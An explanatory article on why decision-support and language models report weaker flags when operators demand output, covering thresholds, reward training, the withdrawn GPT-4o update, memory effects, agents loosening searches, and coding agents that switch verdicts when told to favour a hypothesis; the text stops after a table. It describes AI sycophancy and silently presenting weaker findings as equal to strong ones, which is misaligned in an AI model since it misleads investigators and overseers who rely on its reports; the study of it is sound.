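# Decision-support models that lower their thresholds when operators demand more output

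## What does it mean for a model to lower its threshold, and when is that a fault?

A decision-support model scores, ranks or recommends cases and leaves the action to a person. Banks use such models to flag payments that look fraudulent, hospitals to raise alerts about patients who may be getting worse, and sales teams to rank leads. Each model needs a standard for how strong a case must be before it reaches the person who acts, and that standard can change.

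Suppose an insurance analyst asks a language model to read 400 claims and list the ones that deserve a fraud investigation. The model returns an empty list. The analyst replies that an empty list is useless and that the investigators are waiting for work, and the model then returns three names, each with a short paragraph of reasons. The claims have not changed, and the analyst has given no facts about any claimant. The model may have overlooked three good cases and found them on a closer reading, or it may have kept the same estimate of every claim and lowered its threshold for listing one. The reasons could read the same either way, so the analyst cannot tell from the list which happened.

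### Scores, thresholds and flags

A score is the model's estimate of how likely or how serious a case is. The threshold is the score a case must reach before the model reports it, and a reported case is a flag. A decision rule is a stated procedure for turning scores into verdicts, such as "flag every claim that scores 80 or more". An empty result contains no flags and is correct when no case qualifies. The analyst in the example is the operator, the person or organisation that runs or uses the system and can ask it for more output. The analyst's complaint is an example of operator demand, which is any request, complaint, quota or reward that favours more output without adding evidence about any case.

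Some systems have a threshold that anyone with access can look up. One is Radar, the payments company Stripe's fraud tool. It is a borderline case of decision support because it blocks payments without waiting for a person, but its cut-off is a setting that somebody chose. Stripe's *Risk setting and risk controls* describes scores from 0 to 99 for the likelihood of several kinds of fraud. On the older general risk score, 65 or above counts by default as elevated risk and 75 or above as the highest, according to Stripe's *Supported attributes*. A merchant who wants a different balance can choose a preset such as "Maximize protection" or "Maximize revenue". Radar then uses the last four months of payments to project how much fraud the new setting would block and how many payments it would let through. For one of the controls, the merchant can also set a custom threshold and test it on past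 payments before applying it.

When a language model reads claims and writes a list, its threshold is usually implicit in its judgement, and an outsider has to infer it from the model's behaviour. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this for emergency triage in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They gave models 1,248 variants of patient descriptions written by clinicians and asked, in separate queries, for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. They then looked for the single threshold that best reproduced each model's recommendations from its own probabilities. These thresholds differed widely between models and shifted when the researchers changed how much a model reasoned before answering. An operator who deploys such a model without stating any priorities therefore accepts a threshold that nobody chose, and has no earlier number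 to compare it with if it later moves.

### Telling cases apart and deciding how many to report

A model may start reporting more cases because it has become better at recognising them or because it now requires less evidence to report one. Signal detection theory distinguishes between the two. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* presents it as a framework for any decision based on noisy evidence, such as whether a faint stimulus was present or whether a defendant is guilty.

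Fraudulent claims tend to score higher than honest ones, but some fraudsters file tidy paperwork and some honest people file odd claims. Plotted by score, the claims therefore form two overlapping humps, one fraudulent and one honest. The threshold is a vertical cut through both humps. Fraudulent claims to the right of the cut are hits, and honest claims to the right are false alarms. Lowering the threshold moves the cut to the left, which raises both counts because both humps have some area there. The model could get more hits for the same number of false alarms only if the humps were farther apart.

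Two observable rates are enough to estimate that distance and the position of the cut. The hit rate, H, is the share of true cases that the model flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of other cases that it flags. The function z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a share into a number of standard deviations: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.023) is about −2. If both humps are normal curves of the same width, then

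d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, and it measures how well the model tells true cases from others. Bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. The lower c is, the less cautious the model is about saying yes. When a model lowers its threshold and nothing else changes, c falls and d' stays the same. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) estimates both quantities for language models' decisions to act, and *Correction or Manipulation?* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) estimates them for decisions to give way to a user.

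The following example shows how much harm a modest shift in the threshold can do. A model with a d' of 2 screens 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent. Scores for the honest claims peak at 0, and scores for the fraudulent ones peak at 2.

| Threshold | Bias (c) | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 50 | 225 | 18% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 69 | 661 | 9.5% |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 84 | 1,571 | 5% |

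With the threshold at 2.0, the model flags half of the fraudulent claims and only 2.3% of the honest ones. But honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 99 to 1, so the model flags 225 honest claims, and its precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is 18%. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 catches 19 more fraudulent claims but reduces precision to 9.5%.

The 9.5% figure overstates how accurate the added flags are, because it averages them with the stronger flags from before. Lowering the threshold from 2.0 to 1.5 adds 19 hits and 436 false alarms, so only about 4% of the added flags are true cases. Lowering it again to 1.0 adds 15 hits and about 910 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of those flags are true cases. An investigator who had learned from the first list to expect roughly one true case in every five or six flags would find one in 24 among the first batch of additions.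 If the model mixed old and new flags in one list, the investigator would have no way to check the stronger ones first.

The assumption of equal widths is a simplification. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), which applied the theory to how language models separate correct from incorrect answers, found unequal variances in all the models it examined. A plot of z(H) against z(F) has a slope of 1 when the variances are equal, and the models' slopes ranged from 0.52 to 0.84. With slopes below 1, the d' from the simple formula shrinks as the threshold falls. A change in threshold alone can then look like a partial loss of sensitivity, so a tester needs hit and false-alarm rates at several thresholds to tell the two apart.

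### When a lower threshold is right

A low threshold is not wrong in itself. A model that flags too little also does harm, and the right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) works out the right threshold for classifiers in general, and *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gives a short derivation.

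Let p be the probability that a case is true, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the case goes wrong only if the case is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Leaving the case alone goes wrong only if the case is true, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. The two are equal at

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

and above that probability flagging is the cheaper choice. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1.

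With a cut-off of 0.1, the model should flag many people who are probably innocent. Similarly, Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is most likely legitimate. The rule also works in reverse, so a person's choices can be used to infer how harmful they consider each kind of error. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a paper on evaluating medical tests, describes a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. This implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

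The same reversal works on the 10,000 claims. A claim that scores exactly 2.0 has about a 7% chance of being fraudulent, because fraud is rare. A threshold of 2.0 therefore suits an insurer for whom a miss costs about 13 times as much as a false alarm. A threshold of 1.5 suits a ratio of about 36, and a threshold of 1.0 a ratio of 99. An insurer whose real ratio is nine should set the threshold at about 2.2. Suppose each false alarm costs that insurer one unit and each miss nine. Its errors then cost about 675 units with the threshold at 2.0. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 raises that to about 939, which is more than the 900 it would cost to flag nobody.

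A threshold should change when the quantities used to set it change. If a regulator doubles the penalty for missed fraud, the nine-to-one ratio becomes eighteen to one and the cut-off drops from 10% to about 5%. If the insurer hires more investigators, an hour spent on a false alarm displaces less valuable work, and C_FP falls. New evidence, including evidence about the whole batch of claims, should change the probabilities. Elkan proved how each probability should change when the base rate, the share of all cases that are true, changes and nothing else does. The odds for each case are multiplied by the new base-rate odds and divided by the old. If fraud doubles from 1% to 2% of claims, a claim that had a 7% chance of being fraudulent now has about a 13% chance. The cut-off stays at 10%, and more claims pass it. Stripe offers a similar automatic control, which blocks additional risky payments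 while Radar detects a surge of fraud and then returns to the merchant's default.

A complaint about an empty list doesn't change the penalty for missed fraud, the number of investigators or the share of fraudulent claims. A reward for volume does change the best cut-off, but only for the people who receive it. If a manager gives the fraud team a bonus worth r for every flag, true or false, the cut-off that minimizes the team's costs becomes (C_FP − r)/(C_FP + C_FN). When a missed fraud (C_FN) costs nine times as much as a false alarm (C_FP), a bonus worth half a false alarm halves the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.05. A bonus worth a whole false alarm lowers it to zero, and the team does best by flagging everyone. Elkan noted that, in general, if a false alarm costs no more than correctly leaving a case alone, the optimal policy is to label every case positive. The insurer and its honest customers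 still bear the same cost for each false alarm as they did before the bonus.

An operator who complains about empty lists sometimes means that misses matter more than the model assumed, and might argue that the costs are the operator's to set. But "give me more" doesn't specify a cost ratio, and someone with a quota to fill could say the same thing. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues treat a decision with an unstated cost as undecidable. In their tests, the correct response gives a probability, names the missing cost and withholds the verdict. In their triage paper, Yamin and colleagues recommend that a system ask for the priorities or apply a clearly stated default that favours safety. A model could similarly ask the insurance analyst how many wasted investigations one caught fraud is worth.

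Whatever the analyst answers, the probabilities should not change, because the expense of a miss is not evidence that a particular claimant is lying. Yamin and colleagues tested small language models on cases from 20 datasets, keeping the evidence fixed and varying only the stakes. The models often changed their stated probabilities once payoffs appeared, and they also chose actions that their stated probabilities did not support. Either error can put a weak case on a list. A reader who sees only the list cannot tell whether the cut-off fell or all the scores rose by the same amount, but inflated scores do more damage because they also make weak cases look strong.

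### Open resetting and silent drift

England's bowel cancer screening programme is openly lowering its threshold. The programme sends people a home test that measures blood in a stool sample, and invites those with a result above a set level for further tests, usually a colonoscopy. In *NHS to detect and prevent thousands more bowel cancers* (2026), NHS England announced that the level would fall from 120 to 80 micrograms of blood per gram. It expected 35% more screening colonoscopies each year and about 600 more cancers detected early, an increase of around 11%. If that 11% is a share of the cancers that screening already finds, the added colonoscopies will find cancer about a third as often as the existing ones do, so the added flags are weaker, as they were among the 10,000 claims.

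The health service accepted that dilution knowingly. The UK National Screening Committee's *More sensitive bowel cancer screening test implemented* (2026) reports that the committee recommended a lower threshold in 2018 and that the Department of Health and Social Care commissioned a forecast from the University of Sheffield. The university forecast 36% more positive results a year, with 663 more cancers found and 2,017 more high-risk polyps, growths that doctors can remove before they turn into cancer. Eight services tried the new level first, and the rollout runs in phases until March 2028 so that screening centres can recruit enough staff. Anyone who gets a positive result can find out what level triggered it.

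When the insurance analyst received the three names, nobody had decided that the insurer should accept weaker cases or estimated how many honest customers would be investigated, and the names looked just like ones that would have qualified before the complaint. Lowering a threshold is sound if costs, capacity or evidence have changed, someone with the authority to lower it did so, and the people who read the output know about it. It is a fault when the model adds weaker cases and presents them as equal to the earlier ones.

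A model should disclose a lower threshold because people interpret a flag by what flags have meant in the past. An investigator who has learned to trust the model's lists will open a file, call witnesses and perhaps delay a payment because of a name alone. If a weaker name is labelled as such, the investigator can choose to do less. So an analyst who asks for the three highest-scoring claims, whether or not they qualify, can properly receive three names with a note that none met the standard, because the model has answered a different question and made that clear.

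Other cases are harder to classify. A head of fraud might lower the threshold to fill a quota and tell everyone. That may well be bad policy, but readers of the list can discount the new flags and dispute the decision, and the model has followed its operator's open instructions. A threshold might also have been too high from the start, so that the model happens to improve it by lowering it after a complaint. The insurer would then gain from the extra flags, but readers would still misjudge them, and the model would lower the threshold again after the next complaint whether or not the costs justified it.

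### Sycophancy and ordinary learning from what a user says

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its output to what a user seems to want, against the evidence. A model could do this by silently lowering its threshold in response to a complaint. The phrase "against the evidence" makes the definition hard to apply, because what a user says is often evidence, and a model that ignored it would be a poor assistant.

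Bayes' rule can distinguish updating on evidence from lowering the threshold. It multiplies the odds that a case is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the analyst's statement if the case is true divided by its probability if the case is false. Suppose a claim has a 7% chance of being fraudulent, and the analyst writes that the repair garage on the invoice does not exist. If that discovery is 20 times as likely for a fraudulent claim as for an honest one, the probability of fraud rises to about 60%, and the model should flag a claim it previously left out. Now suppose the analyst writes only that the list is too short. The analyst would write that whether or not this claim is fraudulent, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 7%. An experienced analyst's surprise at an empty list might justify a slightly higher base rate for the batch, but it would still give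 the model no reason to pick out these three claimants.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *BASIL*. They asked language models for the probability of an outcome under three conditions: with no opinion in the prompt, with a named third person predicting the outcome, and with the user predicting it. A shift between the first two conditions may be a reasonable response to somebody's opinion. They attribute any extra shift when the opinion is the user's own to sycophancy. For the small model Llama 3.2 3B, the extra shift was 0.62 in log-odds, enough to turn an even chance into about 65%. For GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 it was about 0.07, which would move an even chance by less than two percentage points. The tasks were forecasts of how conversations would end and judgements about morality and cultural norms. No user demanded more findings, so the experiment helps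 define the fault but doesn't show how often such demands lower thresholds.

A named stranger and an anonymous user may be equally credible about how a conversation will end, but a fraud analyst with years of experience is more credible than a stranger about a suspicious invoice. A fair control in decision support would therefore attribute the same remark to another analyst of equal experience. The remark would also have to concern the case, because expertise gives weight to an opinion about an invoice but not to a complaint about the length of a list.

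Lowering a threshold can be a fault even when the result turns out to be correct. Atwell and colleagues found that sycophancy could bring a model closer to the Bayesian answer when the model had been too slow to update on the evidence, because one error partly cancelled the other. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that a change of answer should be judged by the support available at the time, since an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. By that standard, supplying the three names is still a fault even if one of the claimants later confesses. In the 10,000-claim example, about 4% of the flags from the first lowering would be true cases, so an operator who keeps complaining will occasionally be able to point to a success.

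Shapira and colleagues also give a reason not to aim for a model that never changes its answer. They define factual sycophancy as giving a user's assertion more weight than its evidence warrants, and they compared how often models adopted answers suggested by a user and by a source described as trustworthy. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Sonnet 5 followed the user in 78% of cases and the trustworthy source in 98%, while the figures for Claude Opus 5 were 21% and 27%. Opus 5 was thus much less swayed by users, but it also rarely followed the trustworthy source. These were multiple-choice questions with no list to fill. If the pattern holds for flagging, a model that keeps its threshold when an analyst complains about an empty list may also fail to react when the analyst reports that the garage does not exist.

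## How can demand for output change what a model recommends?

When an operator wants more flags, someone may lower the threshold by hand, but flags can also increase while the threshold stays the same. A developer may retrain the model on ratings or accepted alerts that favour output. A complaint in the conversation, or a stored note about the user, may shift the model's judgement without changing the model itself. An AI agent, a model that runs searches and other steps on its own, may repeat a search with looser criteria until it finds something. These changes last for different lengths of time and leave different traces, so an operator who wants to undo one has to know what caused it.

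### Changing the setting by hand

Police face-matching software scores how similar two faces are and disregards pairs that score below a threshold. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, police can adjust the threshold, and some systems that scan live crowds use 0.6. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police leaders learned in September 2024 of a government-commissioned review of one British system. The review had found that the system was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold to reduce the bias. The following month, forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads" and won a reversal. DESIblitz, citing the Guardian, reports that the share of searches returning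 a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14% under the higher threshold.

The forces' complaint added no evidence about any suspect. The council may have learned something from it about the harm of missed leads, which can leave crimes unsolved. But the 56% and 14% figures count every search that returned a candidate, right or wrong, so they don't show how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. The reversal was a decision recorded in documents that journalists could find.

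A language model has no similar setting, but its operator can write a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before any user types. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, then had a simulated user repeatedly argue against its answers. The model ended with 59.6% of its answers correct when it had no special instructions, 81.9% when the prompt put accuracy first, and 8.7% when the prompt put agreement first. On exam questions where no user argued back, all versions scored between 53% and 55%, so the instructions changed how readily the model gave way but barely affected what it knew. These tests did not ask the model to fill a list, but an operator who writes "always find something useful" in a system prompt may still be unknowingly lowering the model's threshold for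 making a recommendation.

### Training a model on what users reward

Retraining can lower a threshold even if nobody intends it. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce answers, scores them with a reward, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If people give empty results low ratings and the reward depends on those ratings, training will make empty results rarer, including the correct ones.

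A toy model shows how far the threshold could move. It is an illustration and doesn't describe any real product. Suppose a model considers a single case that has probability p of being true. It can flag the case or return an empty result. A good flag earns a reward of a, a bad flag costs c, and an empty result costs e, because the user is annoyed. The expected reward for flagging is

pa − (1 − p)c

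and the reward for returning nothing is −e. Flagging pays better when pa − (1 − p)c > −e, which rearranges to

p > (c − e) / (a + c)

If the reward for a good flag equals the penalty for a bad one, so that a = c = 1, the cut-off is (1 − e)/2. It is 0.5 when an empty result carries no penalty and 0.2 when e is 0.6. When e is 1, an empty result carries the same penalty as a bad flag, so the cut-off falls to 0 and the model does best by flagging the case, however weak it is.

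A bonus for every flag, like the one the fraud team received in the previous section, also lowers the cut-off, but it makes every list longer. The penalty e applies only when the list is empty, so a single claim is enough to avoid it, and any further claim has to pass the old cut-off of 0.5. Suppose the strongest of the analyst's 400 claims has a 7% chance of being fraudulent. With e at 0.6, the reward-maximising list is still empty. With e at 0.9, the cut-off is 0.05, and the list contains that one claim. If an insurer's model had learned from complaints about empty lists, its worst flags would therefore be in batches where no claim was likely to be fraudulent.

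The calculation also assumes that whoever rates the output recognises every bad flag. Suppose instead that raters recognise only a share q of them and reward the rest as if they were good. The cut-off becomes

p* = 1 − (a + e) / [q(a + c)]

or zero if that is negative. With a = c = 1, it falls as follows.

| Cost of an empty result (e) | Cut-off if raters spot every bad flag | Cut-off if raters spot three in four |
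|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0 |

If raters spot only half of the bad flags, the threshold is zero even when an empty result carries no penalty. Ratings from people who can't tell a weak case from a strong one are therefore enough to lower a threshold in training, without any complaints about empty lists.

Real training only approximates the policy that earns the most reward, and developers combine many reward signals, some of which penalize errors that users miss. A language model may also respond to the same rewards by describing weak cases more confidently. The toy model shows which direction the rewards push the threshold, but how far they push it depends on values that a developer would have to measure.

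### Why a correct empty result earns nothing

Organisations usually check only the cases that a model flags, so the model's flags determine which cases get a verified answer. Statisticians call the resulting records selective labels. In the earlier example of 10,000 claims, with the threshold at 2.0, investigators who check every flag will find 50 frauds. The other 50 frauds scored below the threshold, so the insurer pays them and records them as ordinary claims. The insurer can calculate the model's precision from these records, but not its hit rate, which is only 50%.

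Selective labels don't always push a threshold down. If the insurer retrains the model and counts every unflagged claim as honest, the model learns to treat claims like the 50 missed frauds as honest, making similar frauds harder to catch. If the insurer trains it only on the claims it checked, the model gets no examples from below the old threshold and has to extrapolate.

Operator demand is linked more directly to the cut-off by the fact that nobody rewards a model for correctly returning nothing. To confirm that an empty list was right, somebody would have to open the 400 files, and an insurer that uses a model to avoid opening files will rarely do that, so the only feedback is usually the analyst's annoyance. In the toy model, if somebody did check and a correct empty result earned a reward of b, the cut-off would become (b + c − e)/(a + b + c). With a, b and c all equal to 1 and e at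 0.6, it would be 0.47, compared with 0.2 when nobody checks.

Accepted alerts are particularly weak feedback. An investigator accepts an alert by opening a file, often months before anyone knows whether the claim was fraudulent, but the developer hears about annoyance at an empty list the same day. If the developer counts acceptance as success, the model gets the same reward for a bad flag with a plausible explanation as for a good one, and q in the table above is close to zero for such bad flags.

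### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o, at the time a leading model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

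Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it decided to launch based on the users' reaction. The rollout finished on April 25. By that Sunday the problem was clear, so OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday it began fully restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The user trial could not have independently checked the new reward signal, because both measured whether users approved.

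OpenAI's withdrawn model flattered people in conversation, and the company's account doesn't mention lists of findings. The episode is evidence that ratings can shift a widely used model's behaviour in a direction its developer didn't want, and that ordinary pre-release testing can miss the shift. Ratings could similarly make a model report less often that it found nothing, but the episode doesn't show how large that effect would be.

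OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch. Later models have kept a milder tendency to side with users, but it has not grown steadily. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 54 models from eight companies 60 standard requests for advice, each mentioning which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but the upward trend since 2024 was small and statistically insignificant. In Naveed and Fain's tests, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where a model that ignored the user would have scored about 50%.

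### Do users reward agreement?

Training on ratings lowers a threshold only if people rate agreeable or fuller output more highly, and the experiments on this seem to conflict. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants imagined or recalled a conflict with another person and received replies that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Those who received endorsing replies rated them about 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and scored 13% higher on willingness to use it again. The researchers concluded that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy.

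Conlon and Schwardmann found no preference for a more sycophantic AI model among about 1,500 people. Each participant made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how to forecast a company's earnings or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then chatted with an AI model before making most of the decisions. In chats with the ordinary version, 62% of the considerations the model raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for a version instructed to make participants feel confident. Participants rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower, by 0.07 points out of five for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though the evidence for that difference is weak.

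The two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared the usual level of sycophancy with a higher level. Both results could be true if people give lower ratings to an assistant that contradicts them but don't want more agreement than they already get.

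Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions with different versions of one model. On a five-point scale, the version that put accuracy first scored 0.64 points lower than the ordinary version for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two sycophantic versions did not score detectably higher than the ordinary one. The instructions changed the model's tone as well as its willingness to agree, so participants may have disliked how the accuracy-first version disagreed more than the disagreement itself.

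In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), however, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system and chose one to continue with. They chose the sycophantic system 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

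The setting may explain the difference. People who want to feel understood may well prefer a model that agrees with them, whereas many of Conlon and Schwardmann's participants earned more money if they decided well. A fraud investigator who loses a day to every bad lead also has a reason to want good decisions, but an analyst with a quota for referrals gets as much credit for a bad lead as for a good one. Together, the experiments make a moderate penalty for disappointing users more plausible than an unlimited reward for pleasing them. In the toy model, that means e is above zero. The experiments can't establish the value of e, because none of the participants was waiting for a list of findings.

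### Conversation and stored memory

A language model's output depends on all the text it receives, including earlier messages. When the analyst writes that an empty list is useless, the complaint becomes part of the input when the model rereads the same 400 claims. Because no training takes place, the complaint has no effect after the conversation ends unless the system stores it.

Many chatbots now condense past conversations into a profile of the user and add it to later prompts. If a profile recorded that an analyst dislikes empty lists, that note would act like a complaint made before the model had read the first claim. The analyst might have forgotten the original remark, and a colleague who ran the same claims through a different account could get a different list.

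Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured how much real conversation histories change a model's replies. For two weeks, 38 students used a study chatbot for their everyday questions, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from online posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Each model answered with no history, with a student's full conversations, and with a memory profile distilled from them.

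Memory profiles had the largest effect in three of the five models. They raised the rate of sycophantic replies by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which started at 30%, by 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and by 16 points for GPT-4.1 mini. Full conversations added only 12, 2 and 4 points for the same models. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues suggest may matter more than the information about the user. For Llama 4 Scout, full conversations raised the rate by 25 points, while profiles made no significant difference. It also became more sycophantic after long stretches of text unrelated to the user. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change from either.

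Personal advice differs from fraud screening because a model that spares a student's feelings is responding to the student's self-image, while one that fills a list is responding to a request for work. Still, the experiment shows that stored context can change a model's verdict on the same case, and that the size of the change depends heavily on the model and on how the system presents the memory. OpenAI was more cautious in its account of the GPT-4o update, saying it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence that memory generally does so.

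### An agent that searches until something returns

An agent can produce weaker flags by loosening its criteria between searches, even if it applies them correctly in each one. Suppose the insurer asks an agent to find suspicious claims in a database. The agent first looks for claims above £10,000 whose invoices don't match the repairs, and finds none. It removes the minimum amount, then accepts any discrepancy in the invoice, then adds claims that customers filed within a month of buying a policy. The fourth search returns three claims, none of which met the original criteria.

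If the agent stops only when it finds something, it can return an empty result only by running out of attempts. Repeated searches can produce false positives even when the criteria stay the same. Suppose a batch contains no fraud and any one search has a 5% chance of returning a name by accident. The chance that at least one of k independent searches returns a name is 1 − 0.95^k, which is about 40% for ten searches and 64% for twenty. Searches of the same database overlap, so the real figures would be lower, but they would still rise with every attempt. Statisticians call this the multiple-comparisons problem. An analyst who sees only the successful search can't correct for it, because the correction depends on how many searches failed.

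Agents have good reason to try again when a search returns nothing, because the search often used the wrong date range or misspelled a field. One way to tell a repair from a lowered standard is to ask whether the change would still have been necessary if the first search had returned a dozen names. A wrong date range would need correcting either way, but the agent in the example dropped the £10,000 minimum only because the search had returned nothing.

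This route is also easy to miss in testing. A tester who gave the agent's model one claim at a time, with and without a complaint, could find the same threshold in both conditions, because the weakness would appear only in the full sequence of searches.

### When true cases become rare

A threshold can also fall without any demand for more output. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that people widen a category when examples of it become scarce. In the first of seven studies, students looked at 1,000 dots, ranging from very purple to very blue, and decided whether each was blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other, that share fell in steps from 50% to 6% after the first 200 dots. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue,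 while the first group's judgements had hardly changed.

The effect still appeared when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become less common, when they told participants to stay consistent, and when they added a $10 reward for the five most consistent. When blue dots became more common, participants called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue. Other participants judged whether faces were threatening or whether proposals for scientific studies were unethical, and they also widened those categories as examples became less common.

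Nobody rewarded the participants for finding blue dots or complained when they found none. If a fraud team makes fraud rare, its investigators might therefore start to treat untidy paperwork as suspicious without any pressure from a manager. That would be a mistake, because fewer borderline claims should pass the threshold when fraud is rarer, according to Elkan's rule for changing base rates.

A later reanalysis offers a simpler explanation of the effect. In any series of judgements, the preceding items and answers influence the next answer. The reanalysis found these sequential effects even when the share of blue dots stayed constant, and used them to predict how far people's judgements would shift when the share fell. On this account, rarity affects judgements only by changing what people have just seen and answered. The distinction would matter for a language model, because earlier claims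 could affect how it scores later ones if it reads 400 claims in one long prompt, but not if it scores each claim in a separate query with no memory of the others.

The effect may also be less general than the original studies suggest. Transparent Replications (2024), a project that repeats published psychology experiments, failed to reproduce the effect in a version where people judged images of bodies. In their response, the original researchers largely agreed with the project that the design could be more sensitive, for example by including more bodies that were hard to classify.

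Whether AI models widen categories in this way is uncertain. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), Albrecht and Spektor trained a small neural network to sort numbers between 0 and 1 into a low and a high category. They used a long short-term memory network, an older design that processes items in order and retains some information about earlier ones. The first 500 numbers were evenly spread, and 90% of the next 500 were low. On a test set in which high numbers were rare, the network identified only 61% of them and almost never mistook a low number for a high one. It had shifted towards the common category, the opposite of what people do.

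A system that minimises its errors should produce that result, since most ambiguous items belong to the common category when the other is rare. But the network learned from correct answers, and Levari and colleagues' participants received none. Albrecht and Spektor note that feedback can reverse the effect in people too. They also acknowledge that more complex models might behave differently, and a network this small is weak evidence of how a language model that reads insurance claims would behave. A fraud model that is reliably told whether its flags were correct may resemble the network, while a language model working through a long list without feedback is closer to the participants.

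The effects of demand and rarity are hard to separate in an organisation's records, because people complain about empty lists mainly when true cases are rare. If a model flags cases on weaker evidence after fraud declines and managers ask for more flags, either change could be responsible. An experiment can separate the two effects by giving the model the same batch with and without a complaint, then varying the share of true cases without a complaint.

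## Do language models report weaker findings when users ask for positive results?

Several experiments from 2026 test this in statistical analysis, where a user gives a model some data and hopes for a finding. The task has much the same parts as screening insurance claims. The score is the estimated effect with its margin of error, and the threshold is the convention for calling an effect real. A null result, meaning the data show no clear effect, corresponds to an empty list. The most common convention uses the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

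Statistical work is also easier to check than a list of names. A coding agent writes a plan, runs its analyses and then writes a conclusion, so researchers can see whether pressure changed the numbers or only the conclusion. The insurance analyst who received three names after complaining had no such record to check.

### The same estimates, a different verdict

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of human researchers had already studied with the same data. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. Each agent did the task 20 times under each version of the prompt, with no memory of earlier runs. In every run it planned an analysis, wrote and ran the code, and wrote a conclusion, which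 Alizadeh and colleagues classed as supporting the hypothesis or not.

With a neutral prompt, most of the agents' estimates were too close to zero to be significant. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs and Codex in 3. The human teams had declared support at about the same rate, 8 of 72. When told to explore other defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis, Claude Code supported it in 18 runs and Codex in 5.

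| Claude Code, 20 runs per prompt | Neutral prompt | Told to favour the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that significantly favour the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Plans that state a decision rule | 11 | 8 |
| Conclusions that quote a rule from the plan | 10 | 2 |
| Verdicts that support the hypothesis | 2 | 18 |

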